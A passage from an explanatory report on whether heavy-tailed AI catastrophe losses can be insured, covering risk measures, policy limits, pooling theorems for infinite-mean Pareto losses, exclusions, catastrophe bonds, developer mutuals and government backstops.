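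Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit want the US government to run an AI version of the terrorism data call. They report that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond to the existing call, and that the terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. They accept that AI catastrophes could be far larger and could trigger one another, so the exercise might have to grow until it looked little like the original. But insurers already estimate the damage from cyberattacks and biological weapons without AI, and those estimates could be reused. They also point out that terrorism, which people thought was impossible to insure in late 2001, now has a thriving insurance market. That market grew while the government promised to pay most of the largest losses, so it doesn't show that insurers could price the far tail on their own.

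## Insurance when the moments are unknown

Insurers can sell cover against a loss without knowing its mean. They can limit what each policy pays, hold capital against a quantile instead of an average, and pass the largest losses on to investors or the state. These methods keep an insurer's own losses finite, but someone else bears the losses in the far tail.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

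Regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. One way to define such a year is by value at risk (VaR), the financial name for a quantile. The European Union's rules use the quantile at level p = 99.5%, so an insurer should run out of capital in no more than one year in 200. Swiss rules use expected shortfall instead, with p at 99%. This is the average of all the quantiles above p:

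ES_p = 1/(1 − p) · ∫ VaR_u du, from u = p to 1.

As Chen and Wang point out, value at risk is always finite, but expected shortfall can be infinite. For a Pareto loss with tail index α above 1, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times value at risk. With a minimum loss of $1 million and p at 99.5%, the two measures are as follows:

| | α = 3 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | $5.8 million | $34 million | $124 million | $752 million |
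| Expected shortfall | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.4 billion | infinite |

This problem already arises in ordinary insurance. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, a standard Swiss solvency document uses a default α between 1 and 2 for most major damage losses, and exactly 1 for some aircraft insurance. When α is 1, expected shortfall is infinite unless something caps the loss.

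Value at risk stays finite because it does not depend on the size of losses beyond the quantile. Suppose an insurer sells one policy that pays $10 billion if an AI catastrophe happens, and the yearly probability is 0.4%. The 99.5% value at risk is zero, because the insurer pays nothing in 99.6% of years. If capital requirements depended only on this measure, the insurer could sell the policy without holding any capital for it. If it sold a second, independent policy like the first, the chance of paying at least once would be 0.8%, and value at risk would jump from zero to $10 billion. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because it is already $8 billion for the first policy.

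Chen and Wang also mention a compromise, range value at risk, which averages the quantiles between two levels and so leaves out the largest losses. The result depends on the upper level the analyst chooses. For the loss with α = 0.8, the average is $1.1 billion from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile and $2.8 billion from the 99th to the 99.99th.

### What a policy limit does

A policy with a limit c pays the smaller of the loss and c. The expected payout is the area under the survival function up to c, which for a Pareto loss is

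E[min(X, c)] = m/(1 − α) · [(c/m)^(1−α) − α], for α ≠ 1.

With a minimum loss m of $1 million, the expected payout per loss is:

| Limit | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $2.6 million | $3.8 million | $5.5 million |
| $1 billion | $2.9 million | $6.0 million | $16 million |
| $1 trillion | $3.0 million | $8.5 million | $75 million |
| $100 trillion | $3.0 million | $9.4 million | $195 million |
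| None | $3 million | $11 million | infinite |

Like the caps on losses considered earlier, a policy limit makes the expected payout finite when α = 0.8, but it also determines how large that payout is.

The first row shows why an insurer unsure of the tail would offer a low limit. With a limit of $25 million, changing α from 1.5 to 0.8 only doubles the expected payout. An insurer could charge enough for the worst of the three cases without knowing whether the mean is finite, and customers might still buy the policy. The insurer would still need to know how often losses happen. The customer would get little protection, since the policy would pay 2.5% of a $1 billion loss.

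Even without a policy limit, an insurer can't pay out more than it owns. Its shareholders lose at most their investment, and policyholders with unpaid claims bear the rest.

### Pooling

Insurers usually reduce risk by selling many policies whose losses are independent, so that the average payout per policy is steadier than the payout on any one of them. Whether this works for heavy-tailed losses depends on α. A very large total almost always comes from one very large loss, so for large x

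P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n · P(X > x).

With a Pareto-type tail, the extreme quantiles of the total are therefore about n^(1/α) times those of a single loss, and those of the average are about n^(1/α−1) times as large. Pooling 100 policies cuts the extreme quantiles of the average loss to about 22% of those for a single policy when α = 1.5, but multiplies them by about 3.2 when α = 0.8. An insurer that holds capital against an extreme quantile of the total loss would need about 22 times as much for 100 policies as for one when α = 1.5, and about 316 times as much when α = 0.8.

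That approximation covers only the far tail. Yuyu Chen, Paul Embrechts and Ruodu Wang, who wrote *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, start from a stronger theorem that covers losses of every size. Take independent Pareto losses with the same α of at most 1, and weights θ₁ to θₙ that add up to 1. Then

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) ≥ P(X₁ > x) for every x,

and the inequality is strict above the minimum loss once two or more weights are positive. So an insurer that holds a share of several such losses is more likely to exceed any given amount than one that holds a single loss in full.

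The case of two equal shares with α = 1 is simple enough to calculate exactly. Measuring losses in multiples of the minimum,

P((X₁ + X₂)/2 > x) = 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²).

A single loss exceeds x times the minimum with probability 1/x. The average of two independent losses of this kind is more likely to exceed that level, for every x above 1. For example, pooling two losses raises the chance of exceeding ten times the minimum from 10% to 11.5%.

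Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that insurers who each start with one infinite-mean loss may swap entire losses but will never share them, although they would share losses with a finite mean. Adding policies to a pool of infinite-mean losses makes it worse, according to Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*. Their result also covers losses that occur only after a rare triggering event, however the triggers depend on one another, and reinsurance that pays everything above a fixed amount. Both cases fit AI catastrophes better than a model in which every policy has a loss.

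A tail index below 1 does not quite guarantee all this. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that two losses can have the same far tail even though the theorem holds for only one of them. They also construct a compound Poisson process for which the theorem fails over a short period but holds over all sufficiently long ones. An estimate of α from the largest losses therefore supports the rule about extreme quantiles, but not the claim about losses of every size.

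Capping the losses changes the result more. If n policies have equal weights and the same limit c, Chen, Embrechts and Wang's result still guarantees that pooling makes the average payout more likely to exceed a given amount, but only for amounts up to c/n. For 100 policies with limits of $1 billion, c/n is $10 million, which 16% of single losses exceed when α = 0.8. At higher amounts, pooling can reduce risk again. It cuts the standard deviation of the payout per policy from $80 million to $8 million, and the 99.5th percentile from $752 million to at most $129 million (a bound from Cantelli's inequality, which requires only the mean and variance).

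If the only cap were $100 trillion, pooling 100 losses would raise the chance that the average loss exceeds any given threshold up to $1 trillion. Only about 1 in 63,000 single losses exceeds $1 trillion. The risk in the theorem is therefore serious for a government or reinsurer that promises to pay without limit, but much less so for an insurer with ordinary policy limits.

### Limits on losses that strike together

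Policy limits make pooling work again only if losses are independent, but policyholders who depend on the same few AI providers can all suffer losses at once. In Gen Re's example of a poisoned coding assistant, 4,000 policies with limits of $2 million each could cost the insurer $8 billion from one event. The insurer collects only $150 million a year in premiums from all 10,000 of its policies.

Gen Re's remedy is a sub-limit, a second, lower limit on losses from a shared software supplier. At $100,000 per policy, the same event costs at most $400 million, or 267% of a year's premiums. Adding the expected $50 million of ordinary losses brings the total to 300%. Reinsurers often take a fixed share of a cyber insurer's premiums and losses, and commonly cap their liability at around 300% of premiums. The calculation uses only the number of policies, the limits and the premiums, so it holds whatever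 the probability of the event.

The calculation relies on a complete list of shared suppliers. If the insurer overlooked one that every customer used, a single event could cost it $1 billion, or 667% of premiums. The calculation also doesn't determine the price, since an insurer that knows its maximum loss still has to guess how often that loss will happen. The sub-limit moves up to $7.6 billion of the damage back to the policyholders without reducing the total.

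Insurers already exclude one kind of cyber catastrophe. Lloyd's requires standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, and it sets a standard for the exclusion's wording.

### Exclusions, silence and low limits

Insurers' treatment of AI varies widely. The most detailed survey is a RAND report of September 16, 2026, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, who read the policy forms that insurers file with US regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes three groups:

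- Some insurers exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI in January 2026. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them. Berkley, a specialty insurer, filed a much broader exclusion that extends even to what executives say about AI.
- Some cover it explicitly. Munich Re insures developers and users of AI against poor performance, false outputs, bias and several other failures, and a few specialist companies sell standalone AI policies.
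- The largest group has policies that don't mention AI at all. A claim may succeed, but RAND expects disputes. It identified this group by elimination, so its size is uncertain.

The exclusions are recent, and regulators have mostly allowed them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, cites a news report from April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. It also reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover.

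Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriting evidence to insurers, says insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (quoted in Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

Insurers that offer explicit cover set low limits. CSIS puts the highest at $25 million to $50 million per customer and cites reports that OpenAI can get only about $300 million of insurance.

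Gen Re writes that insurers have yet to see a large-scale failure of a widely shared foundation model, which leaves them with "no frequency to observe and no distribution to fit". In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus also disclosed uncapped promises to compensate customers and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover.

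### Why insurers might avoid AI anyway

AI exclusions do not necessarily mean that insurers believe AI losses have an infinite mean. An insurer worried only about the tail would do better to set a low limit than to exclude AI altogether, because the limit removes the tail and still lets the insurer sell coverage. An exclusion like Berkley's rules out even the smallest claims, which suggests that insurers are unsure how often ordinary losses will happen, who will be liable for them and which customers will buy the policy.

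The law is one source of doubt. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits RAND examined, 150 concern intellectual property or the training of models. A single ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something they all do, and insurers would want to avoid that risk even if every claim were modest.

Insurers also know less than their customers do. CSIS considers this the most basic obstacle, since an insurer can't see which models a company uses or whether the safeguards it describes exist. Insured companies may then take less care (moral hazard), and the companies most likely to suffer losses may be the most eager to buy cover (adverse selection). There is some evidence of adverse selection. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident tended to be more interested in cover.

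CSIS cites an assessment by the same body that tests generative AI against nine traditional criteria for an insurable risk. It finds that AI fails outright on the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses and the insurer's access to information. Fear of heavy tails could explain the first failure, but the other two would make insurers cautious even if every loss were small.

The low limits and sub-limits are better evidence of concern about large losses. But they don't show whether the mean is infinite, because a finite but very large correlated loss could also bankrupt an insurer. Anthropic's warning is weaker evidence, because companies list possible disasters in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and they don't have to give probabilities. Anthropic's copyright settlement shows only that cover was scarce, since $1.5 billion is far below the scale of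 an AI catastrophe.

Insurers' silence about AI risk is just as ambiguous. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned nor priced it. Those insurers may think the risk is small, or they may not have thought about it.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point to cyber insurance, which also began with small amounts of explicit cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The comparison is a good reason to expect more cover for ordinary AI losses, but a weaker reason to expect it for catastrophes, because the cyber market has grown while excluding state-backed attacks and capping cover for widespread events.

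### Catastrophe bonds

If insurers can't pool the largest losses among themselves, they can try to pass them to someone else. Chen, Embrechts and Wang find that this can benefit both sides, even when the mean loss is infinite, if the outside party is more tolerant of risk than the insurers. Investors in catastrophe bonds are one such party.

An insurer or reinsurer sells the bond and puts the investors' money in a trust. Investors earn interest above the market rate, but if a specified catastrophe happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes to pay claims. They can't lose more than they invested. For a bond that loses its full value B with yearly probability q, the expected loss is

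qB,

so the tail matters only through q. If a $500 million bond loses everything when insured AI losses exceed $10 billion in a year, its expected loss is $5 million when q is 1% and $0.5 million when q is 0.1%. Losses of $20 billion and $20 trillion cost the investors the same amount.

The price of such bonds can't by itself reveal investors' estimate of q, although some writers hope that trading in them would. If investors demand 6% above the normal rate of interest, they might expect to lose 5% a year and want 1% for bearing the risk, or expect to lose 1% and want 5%. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about the danger than investors do, so someone would still have to carry out an expensive assessment before anyone bought the bonds.

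The bonds also supply only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market, and they are expensive because investors must put up the full sum in advance. AI bonds might cost even more. Hurricane bonds diversify an investor's portfolio because hurricanes rarely affect share prices. But Trout and colleagues note that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the release of ChatGPT, so an AI catastrophe could hit investors' shares and bonds at the same time.

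### A mutual owned by developers

Trout and colleagues also propose a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that the leading AI developers would own and that would cover them against catastrophes. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

A mutual would be a poor way to spread heavy-tailed losses because there are few leading developers. With five members and independent losses, pooling cuts the extreme quantiles of each member's losses to 58% of their stand-alone level when the tail index α is 1.5, but raises them by half when α is 0.8. The losses probably wouldn't be independent either, since developers use similar methods and a disaster at one could bring lawsuits and new rules for all. The mutual could limit what it pays, but victims would then need another source of compensation.

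The better argument for a mutual is that it might prevent losses. Each member would have a financial reason to inspect the others, and together they could pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Like other safeguards that make catastrophes rarer, these measures would help even if the mean loss is infinite. Trout and colleagues think mutuals have the best record of combining this kind of oversight with lasting financial protection, and don't expect outside insurers to provide most of the money.

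### Liability caps and state backstops

The nuclear industry has combined several of these methods since the 1950s. Trout and colleagues explain that under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident. The nuclear companies collectively pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

A similar arrangement for AI might also make developers strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and exclusively liable, so victims could sue only one company in the supply chain. Both rules would help insurers predict who pays. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. Compulsory cover matters because a company without insurance has too little reason to worry about losses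 larger than its assets, since it couldn't pay the excess.

The tiers divide the tail very unevenly. Suppose an AI version used the same amounts, the minimum loss was $1 million and no loss could exceed $100 trillion. The average cost per event to each tier would be:

| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers (first $500 million) | $2.9 million | $5.6 million | $13 million |
| Industry (next $13 billion) | $0.07 million | $1.5 million | $16 million |
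| Government (the rest) | $0.02 million | $2.3 million | $166 million |
| Government's share of the total | 0.6% | 24% | 85% |

The insurers' cost varies less than fivefold across the three columns, so they could probably set a price once they had an estimate of frequency. The government's cost varies almost 10,000-fold. A backstop therefore shifts nearly all of the problem of the unknown mean to taxpayers without solving it, and they would bear either a trivial cost or most of the expected damage.

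The main objection to capping liability is that, if α is low, a developer whose liability stops at $13.5 billion has no financial reason to prevent the losses that make up most of the mean. Some legal scholars would therefore increase punitive damages when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe, so that it pays in advance for harm it could never afford to compensate. But to charge a developer the expected cost of the catastrophe, a court would need to know the mean loss.

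Defenders of a backstop reply that the government already bears these losses, because it would have to rescue the economy after a disaster whether or not it had promised to. If it commits beforehand, it can ask for something in return, such as premiums, security standards or access to information. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

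Promising cover in advance might also reduce the damage. After September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted large construction projects until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues think an AI catastrophe with direct damage of about $100 billion could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew and companies stopped adopting AI. The severity distribution would then depend partly on how insurers react.

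The nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest profit, but no accident has ever been large enough to reach the government's tier, so the profit is weak evidence about the expected cost. The terrorism program gives insurers free protection, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has made them less careful. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI but introduce it in stages, after better incident records and independent checks on companies' safeguards are in place.

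### Cover in the billions by 2030

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues argued that explicit cover for AI agents, with limits in the billions of dollars, is achievable by 2030. A large company would get it by stacking policies from several insurers, each paying for a different layer of the loss. Trout and colleagues think the private market could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions, though with some strain. They consider larger ones, such as a pandemic or the collapse of critical infrastructure, almost impossible to insure privately.

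Their plan is to replace the missing claims history with tests. Insurers would price a policy from the measured performance of a customer's AI system, its safeguards and how the customer uses it, and add a charge for failures that could affect many customers at once. They would also share incident data, agree on standards and investigate every major loss. Insurers have worked together like this before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment, and in medicine they pooled malpractice claims to learn how to make anesthesia safer.

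More than 90% of the businesses in the Geneva Association's survey said they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But a 10% increase may be far too small if the premium has to cover heavy-tailed losses.

The plan is more convincing for ordinary losses than for large ones. Tests of AI systems don't measure severity, which matters most for policies with high limits. To set the charge for shared failures, insurers would need catastrophe models that Trout and colleagues say the industry has yet to build. Until then, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at a model provider. Much of the new cover would therefore leave out the correlated losses that worry insurers most.

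The timetable is also short. Limits would have to rise at least 20-fold in about four years, from the $50 million that CSIS reports, while CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues accept that the plan depends on coordination, because many of its parts are of little use without the others.

Many of the people making these arguments have a financial interest in the answer. Trout and three of the coauthors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Others work for the insurers Generali and QBE or the brokers Aon and Tysers, and one each works for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need insurance themselves. The paper says that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) presents earlier research in favor of AI insurance and discloses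 that the research was complete before Trout joined the company. Gen Re, which emphasizes what insurers can't price, sells reinsurance and benefits when the insurers it covers limit their losses.
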